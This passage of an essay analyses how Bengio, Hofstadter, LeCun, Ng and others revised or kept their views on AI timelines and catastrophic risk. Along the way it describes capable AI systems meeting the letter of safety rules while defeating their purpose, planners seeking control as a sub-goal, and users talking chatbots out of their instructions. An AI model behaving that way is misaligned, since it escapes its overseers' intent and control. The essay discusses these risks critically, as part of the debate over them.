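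If reasoning needed such ingredients, more computing power alone should have brought little improvement. Yet Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had only trained GPT-4 longer, with more computing power and more or better data. GPT-4 was therefore capability evidence for him in the strict sense, because he observed something his own published view had made improbable.

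Bengio was guessing about GPT-4's design, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the model. If he guessed wrong, OpenAI had already found one of the missing ingredients, so his old timeline would still not hold. A more serious weakness in the evidence is that Bengio, unlike Hinton with PaLM's joke, described no particular problem that GPT-4 solved and that he had thought impossible for such a model.

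Bengio still did not think scaling would be enough. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a US Senate hearing in July, he wrote that he and LeCun thought aspects of reasoning were still missing, whereas Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. But Bengio now believed the gap was smaller than he had supposed, and he thought he might know how to close it. He had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks, and he told the senators that this work led him to think researchers "could be close to a breakthrough".

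### The new range

In the August 2023 essay, Bengio was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. His earlier estimate had been "decades to centuries". If the remaining 10% is split evenly, he gave a 5% chance that it would arrive before August 2028 and a 5% chance that it would arrive after August 2043 or never.

His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, dated 24 June 2023, gives slightly different figures. The range is still 5 to 20 years, but as a 95% interval for "superhuman intelligence", and the earlier estimate is 20 to 100 years. He confirmed both ranges to Obsolete. The difference between human-level and superhuman AI matters little on his assumptions, because he accepted Hinton's argument that digital machines with human-level principles would quickly surpass people. He gave no reason for moving from 95% to 90% within about two months,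 which doubled the implied chance of being wrong. Both percentages probably mean only that he was fairly sure.

Even so, Bengio's estimates can be criticized as far too confident, though the criticism is a little unfair. The FAQ gives his old range as 20 to 100 years and his new one as 5 to 20 years. These meet only at 20 years, so at least one was badly off. After abandoning an 80-year range, he might have been expected to choose another wide one, but he chose a range of 15 years. Forecasts of nearer events are naturally narrower, however, and in proportion he had become only slightly more precise. The top of the range fell from five times the bottom to four times.

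Other researchers' forecasts are a bigger problem for Bengio's estimate. In a large 2023 survey that Obsolete cites, the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2047. Bengio's interval ends in 2043, which leaves perhaps 5% for anything later. The survey's definition of AGI may differ from his, and he knew more about machine reasoning than most respondents did, but he would need very strong evidence to give 5% to an outcome that the typical respondent considered at least as likely as not.

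In the FAQ, Bengio also has an imagined sceptic object that researchers often think they are near the summit, only to find another mountain behind it. The history of neural networks offers examples. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, The New York Times once described Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. By 1971 the field had largely moved on to hand-written rules.

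Bengio called the point about mountains "very true", but replied that his concern did not depend on scaling being sufficient. ChatGPT's success, he said, had drawn billions of dollars into the search for what was missing, and the open research problems might be solved in the next few years. He told a sceptic who dismissed the discussion as hype that he knew of ongoing research and had consulted other AI researchers, whose answers suggested that the missing pieces could turn up within a decade. These are reasons to take an early date seriously, but they do much less to justify ending a 90% interval in 2043, which also requires later dates to be unlikely. The ongoing research he knew of included his own project, and scientists are seldom the best judges of how soon their own projects will succeed.

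By July 2024 he was more cautious. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that the breakthrough still needed was to combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo's developers had supplied the rules of the game by hand. He noted that people also make things up and act inconsistently, so the models might be nearer to the human range than their mistakes suggest. But he wrote that progress might also stall, "and it could take decades to reach AGI". That position is easier to defend than the interval he gave the previous summer. As of October 2026, that interval is still untested because its start is almost two years away.

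Bengio's case for acting early did not depend on the 90% figure. Laws and treaties take years to arrange, so even a modest chance of human-level AI in the 2030s would be a reason to start. One sceptic in the FAQ asks whether anybody could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio said that he "used to think exactly like this", but answered that people had proposed controls on atomic power as early as the 1910s, without knowing what form it would take, and that a technology with over 100 million users was well past the Wright brothers' stage.

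### How the risk estimate changed

In the interview with Obsolete, Bengio described his alarm as the sum of two beliefs, "one plus one equals two". He had learned from Russell that making AI safe was a hard problem, and in 2023 he realised that there might be only five years left to solve it.

The FAQ includes a formula that makes the separate contributions visible. Let *A* be the event that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given *A*, let *B* be that somebody deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal, and *C* that somebody makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want. Finally, let *D* be that existing defences protect us anyway. The approximate risk of catastrophe is

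*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*))

Suppose a reader puts *A* at 5%, *B* at 60%, *C* at 50% and *D* at 80%. The bracket comes to 80%, and the risk is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If ChatGPT then leads her to raise only *A*, to 50%, the risk rises tenfold to 8%, even though she is no more pessimistic than before about what superhuman AI would do.

Bengio also changed his mind about the other terms. During the winter and spring he realized that a language model holds a lot of knowledge about people and society that criminals or hostile states could exploit. Someone with little technical skill can turn a harmless model to malicious purposes at almost no cost, by giving it new instructions or a little further training. This raises *B*, because *B* requires only one ill-intentioned person among everyone with access.

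Auto-GPT, a program that appeared in spring 2023, is relevant to *C*. It took a goal from the user, had ChatGPT break it into sub-goals, and acted on them over the internet. Bengio was confident that researchers could build a safe superhuman "oracle" that only answered questions and had no goals of its own, but Auto-GPT showed how easily someone could turn an oracle into an agent by wrapping a program around it. He did not think Auto-GPT itself was dangerous, because ChatGPT was not smarter than people.

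His last premise is that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. In the 2024 essay, Bengio compared instructions to a contract. Developers give a system a main goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language, which is never completely precise. This causes no problem if the system can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules. Otherwise it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a capable system is likely to find one that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. This explains why safety is hard to guarantee, but not how often a system without a guarantee would be catastrophic. Bengio thinks that with stakes this high, those who see nothing to worry about should have to provide strong evidence.

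Soon after signing the pause letter, Bengio explained his reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, and added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. At that point he was mostly concerned with political manipulation, the concentration of power, and companies becoming less careful as they competed. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also kept his distance from long-termism, which gives great weight to the far future, because he considered distant risks more uncertain and harm to people alive today more tangible.

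Two months later he signed the Statement on AI Risk, which is about extinction. In the June FAQ, the sceptic wants to discount distant and uncertain risks, and Bengio replies that the size of the harm also matters and that an uncertain scenario isn't necessarily unlikely. OpenAI had released no stronger model in the meantime. Auto-GPT may have had some influence, but he also wrote that he had started reading more about AI safety, and this reading probably explains most of the second change. He had a reason to study research he had been content to leave to others because GPT-4 had led him to revise his timeline.

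### Emotion before and after

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied saying so. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities on doing something useful for humanity, and he wrote the August essay partly to explain what he meant.

Bengio argued that researchers want to think of themselves as good people doing valuable work and find it painful to consider that the work may be destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. He included himself, saying that he had been "looking the other way" for years. He also wrote that when he thought about catastrophe, he could not put his grandchild, then 20 months old, out of his mind. He suspected that biases were still affecting his judgement, and he asked people on both sides, including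 himself, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

Love for his grandchild may explain how strongly Bengio felt in 2023, but it does not explain why he began to worry then. The child was born around the end of 2021, and Bengio did not raise the alarm in 2022. A critic could still take his remarks as a confession that fear for the child had made him lose his sense of proportion, but the dates do not fit that reading very well. His conclusion was also professionally inconvenient, since it cast doubt on the research he had been pursuing for almost a decade. However, it brought him a good deal of public attention, which can be a motive too.

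Bengio's claim that emotion held him back earlier is plausible, but he may be too hard on himself. Someone who sincerely believes that human-level AI is a century away needs no psychological defences to keep working on it. His earlier range started at 20 years, however, and a danger that might arrive that soon deserved more of his attention than it got. His inattention was probably due partly to emotion and otherwise to his belief that human-level AI was far off.

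If fear distorted his later judgement, it most likely did so at the upper end of the interval, where he left so little room for delay. His later statements offer a partial check, because he has kept the short timeline while becoming less anxious than when he first announced it. The Singju Post, introducing its transcript of a more recent podcast, reports that he has moved from deep anxiety to a more optimistic outlook, centred on building AI that is safe by design. He still thinks that machines could match human planning much sooner than many people expect.

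## Douglas Hofstadter's reversal on neural networks

In June 2023 Douglas Hofstadter also said machines might overtake people in 5 or 20 years, though he added that part of him had no idea. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he had not spent his career building neural networks. He is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University, and he had long expected that a machine would need an architecture about as complex as the brain's to think like a person. As he changed his mind about machines, he also began to doubt his beliefs about people.

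### Rigid machines and fluid minds

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, is about how a brain made of unthinking parts can produce a self. His answer was the "strange loop", a path through the levels of a hierarchy that ends up back at the start (Coy, *The Book That Changed How We Think About Thinking*, 2026). The mathematician Kurt Gödel had found such a loop in arithmetic. He assigned numbers to formulas, so that some statements about numbers were also statements about formulas, and then constructed one that amounts to "I am not provable". Hofstadter thought that a self arises similarly, when a brain's model of the world comes to include the brain's owner.

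This theory allows for thinking machines. Hofstadter disagreed with philosophers such as John Searle who called them impossible, because a brain is physical matter that a computer could in principle simulate. But he had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he came to see AI as the attempt to make rigid systems behave fluidly. He told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had expected this to take hundreds of years.

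One puzzle from his research shows what he meant by fluid. If ABC changes to ABD, what should XYZ change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one, but nothing comes after Z. A flexible solver may notice that XYZ mirrors ABC at the other end of the alphabet, and instead replace the first letter with the one before it, which gives WYZ. Hofstadter thought that people understand most things through analogies like this.

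In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and that human intelligence was as profound as ever. In *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a profile excerpted by Longreads, he said Deep Blue's victory revealed nothing about how people play. That is true, but someone who gives this answer every time a machine masters a skill will eventually have no skills left that set human intelligence apart.

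### Trick questions for Google Translate and GPT-3

Hofstadter's essay *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) argued that simple tests showed the program was far from real understanding. One test, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), describes a home where everything comes in pairs, with "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". A French possessive agrees with the thing owned, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*, and Google Translate wrote that twice. A translator has to picture the couple and find another way to say whose car is whose.

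When Hofstadter translates, he lets the ideas "slosh back and forth" in his mind before he looks for words, according to Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*. He is a very skilled translator, and Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) remarked that he was criticising Google Translate for not being as good as himself. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepted much of what he wrote about translation but said that he went "badly wrong" in a few places.

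He was just as severe about GPT-3 in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for The Economist in 2022. He and his colleague David Bender had asked the model when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave the date 13 October 2017. Another of its answers was that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought there were no concepts behind its fluent prose, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He wrote that machine consciousness was "at least decades away", but asked readers not to hold him to this.

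The questions show that GPT-3 would answer almost anything, but not why. A model trained to continue text will usually follow a question with an answer, even if the question is absurd. After someone showed GPT-3 that it was allowed to criticise questions, it replied that the one about Egypt made no sense, since countries cannot be transported. It evidently had some of the knowledge that Hofstadter thought it lacked, though he could fairly have answered that a person would not need the hint. A reader who tried some of the questions on GPT-4 reported that it needed less help and got them right. These checks were informal, but they suggest that Hofstadter's test had stopped working within about a year.

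### What he said in June 2023

By the time of his interview with Kim, Hofstadter was no longer confident. He described the trauma of having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He said that certain systems had given him pause about 20 years earlier, and that machines had then reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another. His examples were chess, Go, answering difficult questions, writing poetry and translation, though he had called Google's translation program shallow only five years before the interview.

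He also explained why he had begun to take the chatbots' words seriously. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that strung random words together into grammatical sentences. He decided that the words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. In his view, symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things systematically and consistently over a long time. ChatGPT still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (for *n* = 1 the number is 4). But much of its output was now so coherent that he told Kim he had to "start assigning meaning" to it. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness.

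Hofstadter called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems were. The argument skips a step, because a thermometer tracks temperature reliably and nobody thinks it has ideas. A chatbot's symbols are far more numerous and combine in far richer ways, which may be what matters, but then the argument needs a standard for how much richness is enough for thinking.

He was more specific a few weeks later, when David Brooks called him for a column in The New York Times. Hofstadter told Brooks that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complex situation, mostly by analogy. For example, if a columnist hears that you skipped his column and says he never wanted you to read it, you recognise sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier, but now did it all the time. He had studied analogy for decades and could name the ability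 that had appeared, which is good evidence that he was reacting to what the models could do, although he offered no measurements.

Hofstadter's guesses of 5 and 20 years are weaker evidence about the future. He did not attach probabilities to them, and he may have borrowed the range from Hinton, having seen an interview in which Hinton expressed regret about his life's work. He was also unsure what would happen once machines were more intelligent than people. He thought it conceivable that they would destroy humanity, and if they did not, he expected them to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

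### The loop in a one-way network

Hofstadter told Kim he was "completely surprised" that the neurons in a language model fire in only one direction, because he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. Brains are full of circuits that carry signals back to where they started, and loops had been central to his theory of the self since 1979. If a network could think without loops, he said, perhaps the human mind was less complex than he had imagined.

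He was right about a single pass through the network. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. The text so far enters at the bottom, each layer hands its results up to the next, and the top layer gives the probabilities for the next token. Nothing travels back down. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. If *f* is the whole network and *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ are the tokens so far, the program chooses the next one, *x*ₜ₊₁, using the probabilities

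*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

and then chooses *x*ₜ₊₂ using

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁).

Each output becomes part of the next input, so the process as a whole contains a loop.

The loop lets a model do more work than one pass allows. To multiply 17 by 24 in a single pass, it must find the product within 96 layers. If it first writes down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, later passes can add the two results to get 408. Writing 100 tokens takes 100 passes, or 9,600 layers of calculation in sequence.

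This loop carries little information, though. GPT-3 picks each token from about 50,000 options, so each choice carries at most about 16 bits. Later passes can also use the intermediate results of earlier ones, which contain much more information, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. The chosen token is therefore the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. A person who works out a problem on paper and rereads the notes uses a similar loop, in addition to the loops in the brain.

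Hofstadter's stated reason is therefore weaker than he thought. A chatbot's answers come from a process that contains a loop, so they cannot show that thinking requires no loop, and he did not have to conclude from them that the mind is simpler than he had supposed. He could still be surprised that such a narrow loop was enough. His other reasons for changing his mind do not depend on how the networks are wired, because the chatbots could find the essence of a situation, or fail to, whichever direction their signals travel.

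The correction does not support his older theory either. A strange loop requires a system to have a model of itself, and feedback can occur without one. A thermostat, for example, responds to the effects of its own actions but has no model of itself. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls feeding a model's words back into it "just dynamical feedback". He argues that engineers built systems that outperform most people at most clearly defined intellectual tasks without having to design self-reference into them. He concedes that a follower of Hofstadter could say that a strange loop emerges during training, since *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never claimed that anyone would have to engineer it.

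One commenter replied to Aaronson that Hofstadter had used self-reference to explain consciousness, not intelligence. If so, an intelligent chatbot doesn't contradict his theory. But Hofstadter can't easily use this defense, because he told Kim that thinking brings some degree of consciousness with it.

### "Terrified" in 2014

Hofstadter was already afraid of AI in 2014, according to Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), though his published essays and the interview make it seem that he went from scorn to terror in about a year. Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under him and is sceptical that human-level AI is near, accompanied him that May to a meeting with about 20 Google engineers, several of whom had gone into AI after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He told them, "I am terrified. Terrified." Mitchell took her longer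 quotations from an interview with him afterwards, and says they accurately reflect his talk.

Hofstadter's main example was EMI, a program that composed music in the style of famous composers. At the Eastman School of Music, a pianist had played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and many of the music faculty took EMI's for the real Chopin. Hofstadter feared that creativity and even consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce. If a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, he told Mitchell, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. The engineers did not share his fear and seemed mystified by it.

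Hofstadter's fear that machines would surpass people was at least nine years old in 2023, and it did not depend on believing that present machines understood anything. In 2014 he was very sceptical of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would soon surpass people, but he worried that everyone would be "completely caught off guard" if Kurzweil was right. His private opinion of GPT-3 was no higher than his published one. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls an email discussion in which Hofstadter was among those "more impressed by GPT-3's blunders" than by its abilities. By 2023 he had changed his view of the models' abilities and of how much time was left.

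### After the interview

Days after the interview appeared, Hofstadter attacked GPT-4 in The Atlantic. A reader had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter called the text "a travesty from top to bottom" (The Decoder, *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"*, 2023). By his own account, Bach entered the book by accident, after he typed "fugue" at the top of a dialogue on a whim. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes him as saying that the imitation had "zero authenticity" and that he found such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

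The essay and the interview are compatible on most points. A machine can impersonate people badly and be an unreliable authority in 2023 and still be on course to overtake people by 2043. Hofstadter had also told Kim that the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than us. The two are harder to reconcile on whether the systems understand anything. In the essay he stressed that they had never experienced the world outside text, but in the interview he had been willing to credit them with meaning and some thought.

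By 2025 Hofstadter sounded even more sceptical. He had received dozens of emails from people who believed that a chatbot had become conscious, and Marcus reprinted one of his replies in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates Marcus's post to 9 July 2025. Hofstadter saw nothing in the passages he had been sent that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". He warned his correspondent about the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute a mind to a program that produces fluent text, named after a simple 1960s chatbot. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including joy, suffering and the fear of death.

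This is not necessarily a full retreat. The chatbots had produced pseudo-equations such as "Alignment × Love = Awakening", which track nothing in the world and so have no meaning by the standard he described to Kim. An answer about bridges could still meet that standard. However, he also wrote that language models glibly throw phrases about on any subject, which is much less generous than what he said in 2023. He did not mention timelines in the letter, so he did not withdraw his guesses of 5 and 20 years there.

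Aaronson, writing in September 2026, still described Hofstadter as stunned by the success of language models. Norton reports in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, an essay written with AI assistance, that Hofstadter returned to the question in May 2026 in a short paper called "Is there an 'I' in AI?" According to Norton, Hofstadter's answer has changed more than most people who quote him seem to know. If Norton is right, the 2025 letter is already out of date.

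## Yann LeCun and others whose views did not change

Yann LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio, but in 2023 he did not change his view of what they could do or of the danger. He had joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, so he was no less familiar with language models than Hinton was at Google. He had also made many of his objections publicly before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have invented those to explain away its success.

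### The verdict on ChatGPT

In January 2023 LeCun said that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative", because many laboratories and companies had built similar tools. His university republished the remark in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. The Decoder reported that he also called the chatbot "well put together", and it pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the network design all these models share, in 2017. In *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, Carpenter (2023) wrote that the headline looked like "sour grapes" but found the full story less provocative.

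LeCun was right that the techniques were not new, since OpenAI had already used them for InstructGPT. But known techniques can still produce new abilities. Two months later, Bengio found GPT-4 all the more surprising because it seemed to involve so little innovation. LeCun had less to explain, because he did not accept that such models had the kind of reasoning he was looking for.

### Errors that compound

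LeCun's best-known technical argument is about the length of answers. A language model has to build on whatever it has already written. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the range of correct ones, that these errors are independent of one another, and that an answer never gets back on course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

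If the error rate *e* is 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the 1,000-token figure to 37%, but an answer of 10,000 tokens is still correct only about once in 22,000 attempts, so better training would only shift the problem to longer answers.

LeCun acknowledged in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from March 2024, that independence is a strong assumption. The argument also needs the assumption that errors are permanent. Someone who writes a wrong figure in the third line of a calculation may notice it in the fifth. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of correcting itself at each token. In the long run it must go wrong as often as it recovers, so if *p* is the share of the time it is on course, *p* × *e* = (1 −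 *p*) × *r*, which gives

*p* = *r* / (*e* + *r*)

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, the model is on course 91% of the time, however long it writes. The 10% is illustrative, but any steady chance of recovery keeps that share from falling to zero.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which credits the argument to LeCun and others, explains the failure differently. It observes that the multi-page outputs of modern models hold together, and suggests that most tokens are almost certain to be right while a few key ones carry most of the risk. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the probability of a correct answer becomes

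(1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, the answer is right about 60% of the time. This is a useful correction for anyone who assumes a 1% risk at every token, but LeCun's formula also gives 60% when applied to the average error rate of about 0.05%. It would make a real difference if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text. If a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, the chance of a correct answer still declines exponentially.

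Errors can also make later errors more likely. The last digit of 47 × 83 depends only on 7 × 3 = 21, so it must be 1. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models failed on the last digit when they wrote out a whole product, and became more accurate when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may detect an error in its text and then act as if its task were to continue a faulty answer.

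*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how earlier failures could make later ones increasingly likely. If each step has a basic failure rate *q*, and earlier failures add to it in proportion to a coefficient *c*, the failure rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹. With *q* at 0.1% and *c* at 1%, the rate passes 14% by step 500. The paper offers this formula only as an intuition and did not fit it to any model, but it does show that dropping the assumption of independent errors need not lower the predicted failure rate. LeCun's formula therefore does not establish whether long answers must fail, and the long, coherent texts chatbots write are good evidence that they need not.

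### What text leaves out

LeCun's second objection applies to answers of any length. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a self-driving car cannot after millions of hours of simulated practice. He answered that the teenager already has a world model, an internal model that predicts how things behave. She knows that if she turns the wheel next to a cliff, the car will go over. A system without such a model would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn this. He thought babies acquire most of this knowledge by watching, and that no machine yet had as much common sense as a house cat.

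LeCun has since compared the data a young child sees with the text used to train a large model, in a calculation that Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres carrying about one byte a second each. The two eyes therefore deliver around 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the training text, which he says would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

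Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, which was also a problem with Hinton's comparison of digital copies and people. Most of what an eye sends in one second repeats the second before, whereas people write things down partly because they are worth recording. Children born blind also learn that dropped cups fall, although they can learn from touch and movement. The calculation makes it plausible that text is a small part of what people learn from, but it cannot show that a machine needs the rest.

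In 2022 LeCun called filling in missing words "unbelievably successful" for language, and he thought filling in blanks was the best available route to intelligence in general. The method was hard to extend to video because a network can score each of the 100,000 or so words that might come next in a sentence, but it cannot list every way a video might continue. His proposed solution is a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

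He wanted such a model so that machines could plan. His example was a method that NASA uses to compute the trajectories of rockets. The program has a model *f* that predicts the next state of the rocket from its present state *s* and an action *a*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

It starts with a possible sequence of actions, applies *f* repeatedly to predict where the rocket would end up, and measures how far that is from the target. Then it adjusts the actions to reduce the distance. It carries out the first action and plans again from the new position. Engineers can write *f* by hand for a rocket, but nobody can for a crowded street, so LeCun wants machines to learn it.

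A language model has no separate target to test a sentence against before writing it, but it can still write out a plan and revise it, much as it can write out the steps of a multiplication. LeCun's design might well be more efficient, but that would not show that language models cannot plan.

### The object on the table

LeCun also made a prediction in the 2022 interview that could be tested on later models. He said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down.

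The prediction failed within about a year. ChatGPT, whose underlying model at launch had learned from text alone, could answer the question correctly. A sceptic could object that the interview had put the answer on the web by then. Any single question is open to that objection, so tests that vary the wording are useful.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My Bet* repeats a test by Gary Marcus, who had asked GPT-2 simple questions, including one about trophies on a table, and taken its bad answers as proof that a model needs more than a large amount of text. The blogger put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3, which did much better. He also tried a similar question of his own for each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it had not. Because of the improvement, he bets that making models larger will fix such mistakes.

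Other physical questions stayed difficult for longer. Freethink gives the example of putting a tomato and a carrot on a plate, turning the plate upside down to inspect it, and turning it back. The plate ends up empty, but in 2024 language models of GPT-4o's generation often got such questions wrong. They had learned a good deal of physics in training but did not apply it reliably.

LeCun had said that text did not contain the necessary information, but it evidently did. Millions of sentences about trains, trays and spilled coffee can imply that objects move with tables, even if none of them states it. He could still fairly claim that text was an inefficient way to learn physics. But this is the clearest case in which a later model's answers contradicted something he had said, and it should have made him less sure of the premise behind his claim.

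### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun's argument about risk is separate from his views on language models, so he could be wrong about the models and still be right about the danger. A week before debating Bengio in June 2023, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

LeCun thinks that people confuse intelligence with human nature. In a 2022 interview, he said that hunger, pain and the desire for company come from the base of the brain, and that the rest of the brain works out how to respond to them. He argued that humans seek company because their ancestors needed it to survive, whereas orangutans are intelligent but mostly avoid one another, and octopuses become clever within a year without ever knowing their parents. He said that such social behaviours are "not part of intelligence".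 He later applied the same reasoning to power, arguing that the wish to dominate evolved in some social species and that a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

Hinton's argument that control is a useful sub-goal does not depend on inborn drives, so LeCun's examples from biology do not answer it. An orangutan's solitary habits are little evidence of how a planner would pursue an ambitious goal. The argument also applies better to the machine LeCun wants to build than to a simple text predictor, because a program that searches for the actions that best reach a target might find that getting more control helps.

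LeCun would handle this by giving the planner additional objectives that act as guardrails. If *C* measures how far a plan falls short of the task and each *G* measures how badly it breaks a safety rule, the machine would look for the plan with the lowest value of

*C* + λ₁*G*₁ + λ₂*G*₂ + …

where each λ says how heavily a violation counts. He contrasts such machines, which he calls safe "by design", with language models, whose developers add safety afterwards by fine-tuning, according to remarks transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The advantage is real, because a user could not talk the planner out of its guardrails as users sometimes talk a chatbot out of its instructions. But somebody still has to define each *G*, and a plan can score well on all of them and do harm that none of them measures. Bengio's comparison with a contract makes the same objection.

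LeCun does not think anyone needs a complete list in advance. He compares AI with jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without first proving a general theory of safe flight. He expects AI to improve gradually too, with plenty of time to correct mistakes. This is probably his main disagreement with Bengio. Aviation engineers could learn from a crash because it destroyed one aircraft and others could investigate. LeCun's comparison works if early AI failures are similarly limited, but Bengio is worried about a failure too widespread for anyone to correct afterward.

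### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun took opposing sides in a public Munk Debate in Canada on 22 June 2023, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio's partner was Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun's partner was Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student.

The FAQ that Bengio dated two days later is a good guide to his case at the time. LeCun expected developers not to build machines they could not make safe. Bengio replies in the FAQ that one careless or malicious person is enough. LeCun has answered worries about malicious AI by predicting that people will have their own AI assistants to screen out manipulation, much as filters screen out spam. Spam filters work tolerably well because a message that gets through usually does little damage. A filter would have to be far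 better to stop an attack that needs to succeed only once.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), published a report that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds by the end, while the blog Global Nerdy put LeCun and Mitchell's gain at 4%. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although more than 60% of the audience still disagreed with them.

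A shift of three or four points is too small to judge the arguments by. The first vote is more interesting, because two-thirds of the audience accepted the motion before anyone on stage had defended it. The Statement on AI Risk had been in the news for about three weeks. The ticket buyers were not a representative sample of the public, but the vote suggests that many of them had already made up their minds from what they had read and heard that spring.

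### Ng, Brooks and Marcus

Other prominent sceptics also kept their views, though they disagreed with LeCun and with one another about what language models were. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep learning team and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, said in June 2023 that he did not see how AI could cause human extinction. He asked for people to talk to about it, and after speaking with Hinton he reported that they both thought AI models understand the world. This put him closer to Hinton than to LeCun on capability, but he still saw no convincing way for such models to cause extinction.

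Late that year Ng described an informal test. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. It never called the function, and instead suggested measures like a publicity campaign. The result counts against the simplest stories, in which a machine follows an instruction so literally that it kills people. It is much less relevant to Bengio's concern about somebody deliberately training a more capable model to do harm. In 2025 Ng was still saying that people exaggerated the prospect of AGI, and he urged developers to focus on useful applications.

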